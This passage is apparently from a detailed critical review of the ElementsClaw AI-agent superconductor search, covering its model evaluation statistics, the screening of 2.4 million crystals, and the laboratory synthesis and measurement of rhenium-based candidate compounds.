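*ElementsClaw*, the team's ICML abstract, describes these 66 compounds as "rediscovered" by the agent. All of them had already been published as superconductors, and their structures were already in a database. The agent matched the published results to the structures, which makes the compounds usable for training a network like Elements. Adding them to SuperCon3D, which has 1,578 entries, would enlarge it by about 4%.

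Some of the 66, such as niobium nitride, niobium carbide, V3Ga and Nb3Al, have been standard examples of superconductors for decades. The team's reference for V3Ga dates from 1958. These materials are probably missing from SuperCon3D because its compilers could not match them reliably to a structure. Many of the 66 may well be in SuperCon itself, but the team doesn't report how many.

Fourteen of the 66 have a measured Tc above 10 kelvin. The barium hydride BaH12 has the highest, at 20 kelvin, but it superconducts only under pressure. Twenty-one have a measured Tc below 4 kelvin, so they would have failed the agent's threshold if Elements-T had predicted their temperatures correctly.

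The references show how scattered the evidence is. For AlV3, the team cites a paper about inserting lithium into alloys, and for a high-pressure form of aluminium antimonide, one on X-ray diffraction. A person searching for superconductors would be unlikely to open either. But such papers probably repeat a Tc that someone else measured, which makes them weaker evidence than the original report. The list also appears to contain at least one error, giving the formula KOs3O2 for a compound whose cited paper is about KOs2O6.

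The team writes of a "high rediscovery success rate", but calculating that rate would require knowing how many of the 72,000 structures are known superconductors, and nobody has counted them. The 158 show that Elements-T and the literature search can find known superconductors, but not what fraction they find.

### Predicted Tc as a way to rank compounds

The team also used the labels to test Elements-T against experiment. They sorted the 543 compounds with a definite answer by predicted Tc and calculated the precision in each band, meaning the share of compounds that really superconduct. Precision was 15.9% in the lowest band and 72.4% above 15 kelvin.

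If these shares held for new compounds, a laboratory that can make ten compounds would find one or two superconductors by picking from the lowest band and about seven by picking from the highest.

As a yes-or-no test, Elements-T does much worse. All 543 compounds had a predicted Tc above 4 kelvin, so a threshold at that temperature would classify them all as superconductors and be right for only 158, or 29%. With a threshold of 15 kelvin, more than a quarter of the selected compounds would still be false positives. That threshold would also exclude most of the known superconductors, including 55 of the 66 that are missing from SuperCon3D.

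The ranking is better at separating superconductors from other materials than at ordering superconductors by Tc. Among the 66, the eleven with a predicted Tc above 15 kelvin average 20.8 kelvin predicted and 7.6 kelvin measured. The seventeen with a predicted Tc below 6 kelvin average 5.5 kelvin predicted and 4.8 kelvin measured. The first group's average is almost four times the second's in the predictions, but only 1.6 times in the measurements.

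The exact percentages may not hold for new compounds, because the 543 are not a random sample. They leave out the 981 unverified crystals, which are almost two thirds of those that passed the threshold. Depending on how many of these superconduct, the true precision at 4 kelvin could be from 10% to 75%. The negatives labelled by chemical rules also affect the result. If many of them are insulators with a low predicted Tc, part of the rise from 15.9% to 72.4% comes from separating metals from insulators, which is easier than telling which metals superconduct.

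The predicted Tc values also have an unexplained gap near the threshold. None of the 66 falls between 4 and 4.99 kelvin, although seventeen fall between 4.99 and 6. If the team collected positives less thoroughly below 5 kelvin, precision in the lowest band would look lower than it is.

The test can't show how many superconductors Elements-T wrongly rejects, because the agent read nothing about the roughly 70,000 structures with a predicted Tc of 4 kelvin or less. The team could check this without reading more papers, because SuperCon3D already records critical temperatures for its ordered crystals. They could run Elements-T on those crystals and count how many with a measured Tc above 4 kelvin get a predicted Tc of 4 kelvin or less.

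## The classifier and the list of 68,000 candidates

Li and colleagues trained Elements-C on the 158 superconductors and 385 non-superconductors from the literature search, then used it with Elements-T to pick 68,000 candidates from 2.4 million crystals. Elements-C does very well on its own test, but the result is weak evidence of how many of the 68,000 would superconduct. The share could be under a tenth or well over half.

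### From 543 compounds to 3,164 examples

A set of 543 compounds is tiny for a network with a billion parameters, so the team enlarged it by keeping every distinct version of each structure in the papers. Two laboratories that measure the same compound rarely report the same cell edges and atomic positions, because their samples and instruments differ slightly. Each version became a separate entry with its compound's label, which gave 1,138 positive and 2,026 negative entries.

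The extra entries for a compound can help the network learn that small shifts in atomic positions don't change whether a material is classed as a superconductor. But they add no new chemistry, and they give more weight to compounds that many groups have studied. On average, a superconductor has seven entries and a non-superconductor has five.

If versions of one structure appeared in both the training data and the test data, the network could pass the test by recognising near-copies. The team therefore divided the original structures first, in a ratio of about nine to one, and kept all versions of a structure on the same side:

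| | Superconducting entries | Non-superconducting entries |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 983 | 1,865 |
| Validation set | 155 | 161 |

During training, the network gives each entry a score from 0 to 1. For a superconductor, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the score, so a score of 0.99 gives a penalty of 0.01, a score of 0.5 gives 0.69 and a score of 0.01 gives 4.6. For a non-superconductor, the program applies the same formula to 1 minus the score, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties in both cases. The program went through the training set 20 times, and the team kept the version of the network with the lowest average penalty on the validation set.

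### What an AUC of 0.996 means

The main result for Elements-C is its AUC, or "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of superconductors that a classifier accepts against the share of non-superconductors it wrongly accepts, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen superconductor higher than a randomly chosen non-superconductor.

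Suppose three superconductors score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three non-superconductors score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are nine ways to pair a superconductor with a non-superconductor. The superconductor scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scores would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

Elements-C has an AUC of 0.996 on the validation set, which contains 155 superconducting entries and 161 others. Pairing each superconducting entry with each of the others gives 24,955 pairs, and Elements-C scores the wrong entry higher in about 100 of them. With the threshold at 0.5, it accepts 153 of the superconducting entries and wrongly accepts 7 of the others.

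Zhao reports the AUC without explaining it, so readers could easily think that 99.6% of the classifier's verdicts are correct. On the validation set, 97.2% are correct, which is still very high.

### Why the test is easier than it looks

The 316 validation entries come from far fewer compounds. If the team divided both classes in the same ratio, the set covers about 16 superconductors and 38 non-superconductors. The seven false positives could all be versions of one or two compounds. Misjudging one compound out of 38 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 14% for the true false-positive rate. That range is too wide to be of much use when screening millions of crystals.

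The team also used the validation set to choose the final network, which favours a version that happens to suit those compounds. This probably inflates the result only slightly, because there were few versions to choose from. The usual safeguard is a third set of compounds that isn't used for training or selection, but Li and colleagues don't report one.

Close chemical relatives can also fall on opposite sides of the split. Eight of the 66 superconductors missing from SuperCon3D, including Nb3Al, V3Ga and V3Pb, share the A15 structure. A network trained on seven of them will easily classify the eighth. The same applies to polymorphs of one formula, such as the three forms of molybdenum nitride, because the team divided the data by structure.

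Some of the negatives are insulators that the language model labelled by chemical rules, and these are easy to reject. If they make up 80% of the negative validation entries and Elements-C rejects them all, all seven false positives would come from the remaining 32 entries, mostly metals. The error rate for those entries would be 22%, compared with the overall 4%. The AUC for superconductors against these harder negatives would still be about 0.98, so the ranking would hold up well. But a yes-or-no classification of a metal would be much less reliable than the overall figures suggest.

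### What Elements-C seems to have learned

The t-SNE map of the 981 unverified crystals hints at how Elements-C classifies materials. The agent drew the map from the formulas alone and coloured each point by the classifier's prediction. The two colours separate well. Compounds with oxygen or nitrogen dominate the negative region, and metallic compounds, many with zirconium, fill the positive one.

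Li and colleagues describe this as a clear decision boundary. It also suggests that Elements-C relies heavily on composition, and that much of its task is separating metals from non-metals. A much simpler program that uses only the formula might come close to the same AUC. The team reports neither the AUC of such a program trained on the same split nor the AUC of Elements-T's predicted Tc on the same compounds, so it is unclear how much Elements-C adds to the tools the agent already had.

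(Nitrogen is a doubtful sign of a non-superconductor in any case. Eight of the 66 superconductors are nitrides, and so is the candidate with the highest predicted Tc among the 53 that survived the user's filters, Nb5N6.)

Elements-C doesn't seem to have learned much about magnetism. Fourteen of those 53 candidates contain praseodymium, neodymium, terbium, dysprosium, holmium or thulium. Atoms of these rare earths usually carry a magnetic moment, which tends to break electron pairs. A few of their compounds superconduct anyway, but a physicist would normally rank such candidates low. Elements-C scores TbSi2 at 0.978, TmRe2 at 0.967 and NdRe2 at 0.951.

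Elements-C can learn to reject magnetic metals only from examples that someone tested and found not to superconduct. If most of the 385 negatives in its training data are insulators, few are magnetic metals.

### Screening 2.4 million crystals

The screening applied both tools to every crystal, with the agent's usual thresholds of 4 kelvin and 0.5. It took 28 hours of computing time on Nvidia's H20, a processor designed for the Chinese market. At 2 days per crystal, standard DFT would take about 13,000 years on one machine.

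The 68,000 crystals that passed make up 2.8% of the total. Li and colleagues don't report how many crystals each tool rejected on its own, so it's hard to tell whether Elements-C removed many that Elements-T had accepted.

Elements-T and Elements-C start from the same trained network, and both score the magnetic rare-earth compounds too highly, so their errors probably overlap a good deal. The more their errors overlap, the less the second filter adds. If each wrongly accepted 10% of non-superconductors, 1% would pass both filters if the errors were unrelated, compared with 10% if the errors were identical.

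The team also doesn't describe a literature search for the 68,000 candidates, which would take about 45 times as much work as the first search. The list may therefore include known superconductors and materials that someone has already tested without success.

### What "stable" means for these crystals

The 2.4 million crystals come from the stable part of the data used for Elements' general training. That part has 5.75 million crystals from six sources:

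| Source | Crystals (millions) | Main test for inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| NOMAD | 3.3 | Atoms at rest |
| Alexandria | 1.4 | At most 0.08 eV per atom above hull |
| GNoME | 0.5 | On or near the hull, according to its publishers |
| JARVIS-QETB | 0.45 | Small forces on the atoms |
| Materials Project relaxations | 0.2 | Small forces on the atoms |
| OQMD | 0.1 | At most 0.08 eV per atom above hull |

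The team doesn't explain how 5.75 million became 2.4 million. It probably removed duplicates, since it calls the 2.4 million "distinct" and several of these databases cover the same compounds. Leaving out NOMAD would also give roughly 2.4 million.

"Stable" is a looser standard for the 68,000 candidates than in the agent's procedure for new formulas, which requires an energy above hull below 0.05 eV per atom. A crystal from Alexandria at 0.07 eV per atom would fail that test but could still be on the list.

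Most of these crystals are also known only from calculations. Google DeepMind's GNoME project used neural networks to propose crystals and DFT to check their energies. Many Alexandria entries come from similar searches, and JARVIS-QETB covers all 2,080 pairs of 65 elements, whether or not anyone has made a compound of them. Chen and colleagues searched 208,425 known structures to build SuperCon3D. That number is only 9% of the 2.4 million crystals screened, so laboratories have probably never made about nine in ten of the screened crystals.

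A calculated entry can also have the right formula but the wrong structure, in which case its predicted Tc is for a crystal that may not exist. GNoME, for example, lists Zr4VRe7 as orthorhombic, but the team found that the laboratory's sample was hexagonal.

### How many of the 68,000 might superconduct

The AUC doesn't depend on how common superconductors are. In the example with six materials, a threshold of 0.5 accepts three, two of which superconduct. If there were 100 copies of each non-superconductor, the AUC would still be 0.89, because the same share of pairs would be in the right order. But the threshold would accept 102 materials, and only two of them would superconduct.

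The share of Elements-C's positives that are correct also depends on how common superconductors are in the collection. About half of its validation entries are superconductors, and 95.6% of the entries it labels as superconductors are correct. From this, Li and colleagues conclude that its positives have "a remarkably high probability of being genuine superconductors". If only 1% of the collection were superconductors and the error rates stayed the same, 19% of its positives would be correct.

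Elements-T improves on this by removing many non-superconductors as well. Nobody has measured the error rates of the two tools together, but a calculation with assumed rates shows what they could mean. Suppose that 1% of the 2.4 million crystals superconduct above 4 kelvin, and that the two filters keep 90% of those and 2% of the rest:

- There are 24,000 superconductors, and the filters keep 21,600.
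- There are 2,376,000 other crystals, and the filters keep 47,520.
- The list has 69,120 entries, and 31% of them are real.

This comes very close to the actual length of the list, even though more than two thirds of the entries are wrong. Other assumptions fit equally well. If the list has exactly 68,000 entries and the filters keep 90% of all superconductors, the result depends on how common superconductors are:

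| Share of the 2.4 million that superconduct | Real superconductors on the list | Share of the list that is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10,800 | 16% |
| 1% | 21,600 | 32% |
| 2% | 43,200 | 64% |
| 3% | 64,800 | 95% |

The first screening gives some idea of which rows are realistic. Of its 72,000 crystals, 158 (0.2%) were known superconductors with a predicted Tc above 4 kelvin. The share would rise to only 1.6% even if all 981 unverified crystals superconduct too. If none do, the same 0.2% share of the 2.4 million would fill less than a tenth of the list.

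Calculations point to somewhat higher numbers. In both sets of calculations behind Elements-T, about a tenth of the crystals had a Tc above 5 kelvin, but the physicists had already selected metals that looked promising. If a fifth of the 2.4 million crystals would pass a similar selection, about 2% of the total would superconduct above 5 kelvin. Cerqueira and colleagues confirmed 62% of their own network's picks by calculation. The share of ElementsClaw's candidates that superconduct is probably no higher than about that, because ElementsClaw doesn't exclude magnetic compounds as they did.

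The 2.8% pass rate in the mass screening is a little worrying because it is much higher than the rate in the first screening. There, Elements-C accepted 314 of the unverified crystals, which together with the 158 known superconductors made up 0.7% of the 72,000. The calculated databases may contain more metallic compounds than the laboratory collections do. But the tools may also make more mistakes on crystals unlike any that laboratories have studied, and we can't tell from the pass rate alone which explanation is right.

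All these percentages concern whether a crystal would superconduct if someone made it. A laboratory could make and confirm only a smaller share.

A random sample would narrow the range considerably. If physicists ran the full calculation on 50 randomly chosen candidates and 16 of them superconducted, the estimate for the whole list would be 32%, give or take 13 percentage points. Each calculation takes roughly 2 days, so a single group could do this. The calculations leave out some effects, such as magnetism, so some of the 50 would also have to be made in the laboratory. The one compound the team has made from the list, Zr3ScRe8, does superconduct, but the team chose it because it resembled earlier successes, so its success is weak evidence about a typical entry.

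### Why 68,000 and 2,000 are different kinds of number

Li and colleagues compare the 68,000 candidates with the roughly 2,000 ordered crystals in SuperCon and write that the screening vastly expands the known superconducting space. This comparison makes the list look like a 34-fold increase in known superconductors. *ElementsClaw*, the ICML abstract, more cautiously calls the 68,000 "high-confidence candidates".

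SuperCon's entries come from samples that someone made, cooled and measured, while the new list contains crystals that two neural networks gave high enough values. The new list also has only ordered crystals, whereas SuperCon as a whole has many doped compounds.

Near-duplicates may also add to the count. Rare-earth elements are so chemically similar that a calculated database often lists the same structure repeatedly with different rare earths. The team names five compounds on the list that are related to its earlier ones, all with a predicted Tc above 9 kelvin. Two of them, LuZrRe4 and TmZrRe4, differ only in the rare-earth element. Lutetium, unlike thulium, is normally non-magnetic in such compounds, so LuZrRe4 is a much more promising candidate.

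Even so, the list could be very valuable. If only 3% of the candidates are superconductors, the list contains about as many as the 2,000 ordered crystals in SuperCon, though some may be in both. It is hard to tell which candidates are the superconductors.

Another collection from 2026 falls between the two in both size and reliability. *New Superconductor Map Reveals Materials That Could Withstand Magnetic Fields* (Osama, 2026) describes a database of nearly 7,300 conventional superconductors for which researchers calculated critical magnetic fields from first principles. The critical field is the strongest magnetic field in which a material still superconducts, and the highest value in the database is 66.9 tesla. The critical field matters for magnets because a wire that superconducts at 15 kelvin is useless if its own field destroys its superconductivity. Elements-T doesn't predict critical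 fields, so ElementsClaw can't use them to rank its candidates.

### The public database

DAMO has put the results online, where researchers can use them for free, according to 赵. The database covers all 2.4 million crystals, not just the 68,000 candidates, so physicists can also look up materials that the agent rejected. This lets them check the tools against known superconductors and choose stricter limits than the agent's. 赵 doesn't list the values given for each crystal, but both uses require at least the predicted Tc and the Elements-C score.

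Stricter limits could help a great deal. A score of 0.5 means a 50% chance of superconductivity only in a collection with the same mix as the training set, where about a third of the entries were superconductors. Suppose only 10% of the crystals with a predicted Tc above 4 kelvin superconduct, and the scores are accurate for the training mix. A score of 0.5 then corresponds to a chance of about 17%, a score of 0.9 to 65%, and a score of 0.986 to 94%. The 94% figure is probably too optimistic, because Zr2VRe3 had a score of 0.986 and failed in the laboratory. Still, someone able to study only 20 compounds should start near the top of the ranking and should probably leave out compounds with magnetic elements.

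Sorting by predicted Tc instead is riskier, because the largest predictions tend to have the largest errors. The team sorted this way to choose the 49 candidates shown in the supplement, after removing all compounds that contain hydrogen or boron. It gives no reason for removing them, but it may have done so because compounds with these light elements, which vibrate fast, would otherwise have filled the top of the list.

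Anyone who publishes work based on the database will also need to record which version they used, since retraining either tool would change the predictions. Ishii explains that NIMS replaced SuperCon's ageing search interface with a downloadable datasheet and gives each update a permanent identifier that users can cite.

Zhao reported in July 2026 that many of the candidates were still unexplored. As of early December, no outside group appears to have announced a new superconductor from the list. Five months is a short time to choose a compound, make it, measure it and publish the result.

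## What the laboratory made and measured

The physics group melted eight samples. Seven were candidates for superconductivity, and six of those superconduct, with critical temperatures between 2.5 and 6.5 kelvin. The eighth, HfZrRe, was a check on the stability predictions. The tools had rejected it, and it separated into a mixture instead of forming a single compound. The headline figure is four new superconductors rather than six, apparently because three of the six share a structure and differ in their proportions of hafnium and zirconium, and Li and colleagues list only one of the three.

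### From 981 compounds to two chemical systems

All eight samples contain rhenium, and all but one contain zirconium. The search narrowed this far when the agent mapped and filtered the 981 unverified compounds. Of those that remained, Hf21Re25, Zr2VRe3 and Zr21Re25 had the highest classifier scores.

Zr2VRe3 led directly to the zirconium–vanadium–rhenium system. The hafnium–zirconium–rhenium system required another step, because neither of the other two compounds contains all three of its metals. Hafnium is directly below zirconium in the periodic table and its atoms are almost the same size, so the two metals replace each other easily in crystals. When the agent surveyed this system, it also found four known superconductors: HfRe2, ZrRe2, Hf5Re24 and Zr5Re24.

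The classifier scored the top three between 0.984 and 0.986, only slightly above Nb5N6 at 0.977 and Nb2Al and Y2CoRu3, both at 0.972. A slightly different training run could have led the laboratory to make niobium or yttrium compounds instead.

### A grid of twelve-atom formulas

The agent looked for unlisted compounds on its grid of hafnium–zirconium–rhenium formulas, each with 12 atoms. Twelve suits this family because the unit cell of ZrRe2 also holds 12 atoms, so each step on the grid swaps one atom in a cell of that size. The grid leaves out compounds with larger repeating units, such as Hf21Re25.

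Li and colleagues plot the grid as a triangle with one metal at each corner and colour it by a combined score:

score = 0.5 × Tc − 0.25 × formation energy − 0.25 × energy above hull

The program first rescales each quantity so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. A high predicted Tc raises the score, and high energies lower it. The best possible score is 0.5 and the worst is −0.5.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that predicted Tc on the grid ranges from 2 to 10 kelvin, formation energy from −0.40 to 0 eV per atom, and energy above hull from 0 to 0.20 eV per atom. A formula with a Tc of 8 kelvin, a formation energy of −0.32 and an energy above hull of 0.02 has rescaled values of 0.75, 0.2 and 0.1, which give a score of 0.30. Another formula, with values of 10 kelvin, −0.10 and 0.12, has rescaled values of 1, 0.75 and 0.6, which give a score of 0.16. The second formula has the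 highest predicted Tc on the grid but scores lower because it is much less stable.

Rescaling also makes the weights depend on the spread of the values. If predicted Tc varied by only 2 kelvin across the grid, half of the score would depend on differences smaller than Elements-T's usual error. The effect is limited because the score only colours the map, while the agent's usual fixed thresholds decide which formulas pass.

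From the formulas that passed, the agent and the team chose HfZr3Re8, HfZrRe4 and Hf3ZrRe8. These are the only formulas on the grid that contain both hafnium and zirconium and in which eight of every 12 atoms are rhenium. They lie on a straight line between two of the known superconductors, ZrRe2 and HfRe2.

### Melting the metals

Rhenium melts at about 3,180 °C, so ordinary furnaces are of little use. The physicists used arc melting, in which an electric arc melts the metals in seconds. Because hot zirconium and hafnium react readily with oxygen, they weighed out the powders in an argon-filled glove box, pressed them into 3-gram pellets, and melted each pellet under argon on a water-cooled copper plate. The water keeps the copper from melting into the sample.

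The bottom of the pellet stays cooler than the top and mixes less well, so the physicists turned each sample over and melted it again, at least eight times in all. For every compound except Hf21Re25, they weighed out the metals in exactly the proportions of the formula.

### What each measurement can prove

The same laboratory had earlier run a full set of tests on the compound ZrRe2. In *Weakly Coupled Type-II Superconductivity in a Laves compound ZrRe2*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) made the compound by arc melting and ran four kinds of measurement on a single batch. The senior author, Shifeng Jin, also supervised the laboratory work for ElementsClaw. The ElementsClaw samples went through three of the four kinds of measurement, though not every sample went through all three.

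**X-ray diffraction** identifies the crystal structure. X-rays of a known wavelength reflect strongly from a powder only at certain angles, which depend on the distances between layers of atoms. These reflections appear as peaks in the measured pattern, and the peaks' heights depend on which atoms sit where. In a procedure called Rietveld refinement, a program calculates the pattern that a proposed structure would produce, then adjusts the cell and the atomic positions to best fit the measured pattern. The remaining misfit was 7.2% for ZrRe2 and about 5 to 6% for the new compounds whose misfit Li and colleagues report.

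A good fit to the X-ray data shows that most of the sample has the proposed structure, but the fit can be good even if a percent or so is an impurity. Some elements are also hard to tell apart, because atoms scatter X-rays roughly in proportion to their number of electrons. Hafnium, with 72 electrons, is easy to distinguish from zirconium, with 40, but looks almost the same as rhenium, with 75.

**Resistance** shows whether current can cross the sample without loss. The physicists cut a thin slice and attached four wires, two to carry the current and two to measure the voltage, so that the resistance of the contacts didn't affect the result. Zero resistance proves that at least one continuous superconducting path crosses the slice, but that path could be a thread of impurity. This is a particular concern here because so many compounds of these metals superconduct.

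**Magnetic susceptibility** measures how strongly a sample responds to a magnetic field. On the scale used here, a sample that keeps the field out of its whole volume has a value of −1. A value of −0.03 means the sample shields only about 3% of its volume.

The raw readings need a correction for shape. A sample that pushes the field aside crowds it around its edges, which makes the response look stronger than it is. The raw value for Zr3ScRe8 was −1.49, which is impossible as a property of the material itself. Li and colleagues correct it with two formulas, in which H and D are the height and diameter of the cylinder of packed powder:

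N = 1 / (1 + 1.6 H/D)

χ(true) = χ(observed) / (1 − N × χ(observed))

The published values for Zr3ScRe8 imply a demagnetizing factor N of about 0.42, for a cylinder slightly shorter than it is wide. The corrected susceptibility is −0.92. Such corrections are approximate, and Yu and colleagues still had 115% shielding for ZrRe2 after correcting their data.

Shielding is also an imperfect measure of how much of a sample superconducts. A thin superconducting shell around a non-superconducting grain can keep the magnetic field out of the whole grain, which leads to an overestimate. Shielding can also give an underestimate in a fine powder, because the field always enters a thin layer at the surface of each grain. Yu and colleagues put the depth of this layer at 331 nanometres in ZrRe2. By the standard formula for a sphere, a ZrRe2 grain 10 micrometres across would shield about four fifths of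 its volume, and one 2 micrometres across only about a third.

**Heat capacity**, the energy needed to warm a sample by one degree, avoids both problems. It jumps at Tc in proportion to the amount of material that becomes superconducting. A 3% impurity produces only 3% of the full jump, whether it forms a thread, a shell or scattered grains. Yu and colleagues measured the heat capacity of ZrRe2 with and without a 12 tesla magnetic field, which suppresses its superconductivity, and concluded that 97% of the sample superconducts.

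Li and colleagues report no heat capacity measurements for the new compounds. These would also have tested Elements-T more closely, because physicists can use them to estimate the electron–phonon coupling, λ. Yu and colleagues obtained a λ of 0.69 for ZrRe2 this way. With an estimate of λ for each new compound, Li's team could have checked whether a wrong Tc came from a wrong λ.

The table gives the results for all seven candidates. The shielding values for the first six are those that Li and colleagues list after the shape correction:

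| Compound | Resistance starts to drop (K) | Resistance reaches zero (K) | Magnetic signal starts (K) | Shielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zr3ScRe8 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 92% |
| HfZrRe4 | 6.7 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 94% |
| HfZr3Re8 | – | – | 5.9 | 24% |
| Hf3ZrRe8 | – | – | 5.7 | 24% |
| Zr4VRe7 | 5.1 | below 3 | 3.5 | 57% |
| Hf21Re25 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3% |
| Zr2VRe3 | – | not by 2 K | 8.5 | 0.3% or 1% |

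Li and colleagues plot resistance curves only for Zr3ScRe8 and Hf21Re25. The version of their paper dated 29 April 2026 omits the resistance results for the two vanadium compounds.

### Hf21Re25: a structure already on file

Hf21Re25, whose structure was already known, was the hardest sample to make. When the physicists melted hafnium and rhenium in the exact ratio of 21 to 25, they got a mixture of Hf21Re25 and HfRe2. HfRe2 superconducts at roughly 5 kelvin, so even a little of it could have hidden the behaviour of Hf21Re25.

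HfRe2 contains proportionally more rhenium than Hf21Re25, so extra hafnium should make it less likely to form. The physicists tried five starting ratios, from 1 to 1.4 hafnium atoms per rhenium atom, and got the purest sample at 1.2. X-ray diffraction showed that it was more than 95% Hf21Re25, with a trace of leftover hafnium. Pure hafnium superconducts only below 0.12 kelvin, so it cannot explain a signal at 2.5 kelvin. The sample's resistance starts to drop at 3 kelvin, and HfRe2's superconducting transition would have appeared well above that, which is further evidence that HfRe2 did not cause the signal.

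This rules out HfRe2 convincingly, but it doesn't prove that Hf21Re25 superconducts throughout. The sample shields only 3% of its volume, and up to 5% of it may be impurities. An impurity could therefore produce the whole signal if it superconducted at the right temperature. Pure hafnium doesn't, but hafnium with rhenium dissolved in it might.

The quantities are also puzzling. At a ratio of 1.2, there are 30 hafnium atoms for every 25 of rhenium, but Hf21Re25 needs only 21. About a sixth of all the atoms should have been left over as hafnium, far more than a trace. The compound may have absorbed some of the excess, since Li and colleagues call it non-stoichiometric, meaning that its composition can vary. Some metal may also have been lost during melting. Yu and colleagues weighed their ZrRe2 samples afterwards and found losses below 1%, but the ElementsClaw paper gives no such figure.

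The shielding may be weak only because much of the sample had not yet become superconducting. The resistance does not reach zero until 2 kelvin, which is about as cold as these measurements go, and the shielding could rise steeply on further cooling. A measurement at 0.5 kelvin would probably settle the question. For now, Hf21Re25 is the least certain of the six successes, even though Li and colleagues describe the magnetic curves of all six as definitive evidence.

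### HfZrRe4 and its neighbours: generated structures

Of all the samples, HfZrRe4 has the strongest magnetic evidence of superconductivity. It shields 94% of its volume from a magnetic field, which is too much for a minor impurity to explain. Its resistance also reaches zero, and X-ray diffraction shows that the sample is nearly pure. HfZrRe4 was a harder test of the agent than Hf21Re25 because the agent had to generate the compound's structure.

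HfZr3Re8 and Hf3ZrRe8 became superconducting at almost the same temperatures, 5.9 and 5.7 kelvin, but their shielding fractions were only 24%. A minor impurity in a nearly pure sample still couldn't produce that much shielding unless it coated the grains. Fine powder could account for the low values, but Li and colleagues don't give the grain sizes. They also report no resistance measurements for these two compounds.

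Li and colleagues write that the measured structures closely agree with the predicted ones, though this agreement concerns the framework more than the position of each atom. Elements-G assigns a specific element to every site, but the paper describes these three compounds as substitutional solid solutions, in which hafnium and zirconium atoms share the same set of sites more or less at random. X-rays show only the average across those sites.

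This mixing also makes the compounds easier to form than Elements-E can predict, because random arrangements have higher entropy, which favours them at high temperature. In HfZrRe4, hafnium and zirconium share a third of the sites equally, which lowers the free energy by about 0.04 eV per atom at 2,000 kelvin. That is nearly as much as the agent's stability margin of 0.05 eV per atom. The three successes therefore show that the predictions led to compounds chemists can make, but not that the calculated energies were accurate.

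The team also tested HfZrRe, which was predicted to be unstable because its energy above hull was more than twice the limit. They arc-melted it like the others, and it separated into several phases. This is a useful control, since many groups make only the compounds they expect to work. But it is only one sample, and it was well beyond the limit. A formula with a predicted energy above hull of 0.06, closer to the limit, would have tested the threshold more severely. So would heating the sample for a long time after melting, because arc-melted samples cool too quickly for some compounds to form.

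### The two vanadium compounds

The laboratory had one success and one failure in the zirconium–vanadium–rhenium system. The success was Zr4VRe7. GNoME lists this compound as orthorhombic, with three unequal cell edges at right angles, but ElementsClaw predicted a hexagonal structure with lower energy. X-ray diffraction confirmed that the sample was hexagonal.

Li and colleagues present this as a correction of the database, but the two structures may be more alike than their different symmetry labels imply. If GNoME's entry places vanadium on one particular rhenium site, that placement alone can break the hexagonal symmetry, while a sample with vanadium scattered over equivalent sites would look hexagonal on average. The paper's own label is also uncertain, because it gives the symmetry of both Zr4VRe7 and the parent compound, presumably ZrRe2, as P6/mmm, but Yu and colleagues refined ZrRe2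 in a different hexagonal group, P6₃/mmc.

In the magnetic test, Zr4VRe7 starts to superconduct at 3.5 kelvin. The main text gives its shielding as more than 70%, but the supplement lists 68% before the shape correction and 57% after it. Even 57% is too high to come from a minor impurity. The resistance starts to drop at 5.1 kelvin, well above the magnetic onset, which suggests that the sample is uneven, perhaps with less vanadium in some grains than in others.

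Zr2VRe3 had the second-highest predicted Tc of the 53 candidates. The physicists made the intended compound, but its resistance was still above zero at 2 kelvin. A magnetic signal appeared at 8.5 kelvin, a higher temperature than in any of the successful samples, but the shielding was tiny, about 0.3% according to the main text and about 1% according to a caption in the supplement. Li and colleagues attribute the signal to a trace impurity, which they don't identify. The signal would be consistent with ZrV2, a known superconductor with a Tc between 8 and 9 kelvin.

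Li and colleagues attribute the failure to magnetic vanadium atoms, but vanadium is not usually magnetic in metals. Pure vanadium superconducts at 5.3 kelvin, and the agent's literature search found several vanadium compounds that superconduct, including V3Ga at 15 kelvin. If the vanadium in Zr2VRe3 were magnetic, the sample's susceptibility above any superconducting transition should rise in a characteristic way as the sample cools. They don't report checking for this rise.

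A comparison with ZrRe2 suggests a simpler possibility. All three compounds have four zirconium atoms per 12, so vanadium replaces rhenium:

| Compound | Vanadium atoms per 12 | Magnetic Tc (K) |
|---|---|---|
| ZrRe2 | 0 | 6.2 |
| Zr4VRe7 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Zr2VRe3 | 2 | None in bulk down to 2 |

The first vanadium atom lowers Tc by 2.7 kelvin. If the second lowered it by the same amount, Zr2VRe3 would superconduct at about 0.8 kelvin, below the lowest temperature measured, but two points are too few to establish a trend. Yu and colleagues calculate that the electrons that can pair in ZrRe2 come mainly from rhenium, so replacing rhenium could weaken superconductivity even if vanadium were not magnetic. Both explanations could be partly right.

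### Zr3ScRe8: chosen by analogy

The vanadium results helped shape the last choice. Li and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which replacing rhenium weakened or destroyed superconductivity, while replacing zirconium left it largely intact, so they kept the rhenium framework whole when they chose from the 68,000 candidates. In Zr3ScRe8, scandium replaces one zirconium atom in four.

The X-ray diffraction data fit a structure with scandium on the zirconium sites. That placement is fairly dependable, because scandium has only 21 electrons, far fewer than rhenium, and would stand out on a rhenium site. The sample shields 92% of its volume from a magnetic field and has zero resistance, so the evidence for bulk superconductivity is about as strong as for HfZrRe4.

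Li and colleagues report three temperatures for the superconducting transition in Zr3ScRe8. As the sample cools, its resistance begins to drop at 6.8 kelvin, the magnetic signal starts at 6.5 kelvin, and the resistance reaches zero at 6.0 kelvin. The temperatures differ because no sample is perfectly uniform, and grains with slightly different compositions or strains become superconducting at slightly different temperatures. The first few superconducting grains let some of the current bypass ordinary metal, which lowers the resistance. The magnetic signal appears once there are enough superconducting grains to shield a measurable volume from the magnetic field, even if the grains don't touch. Zero resistance requires an unbroken chain of superconducting grains from one voltage contact to the other.

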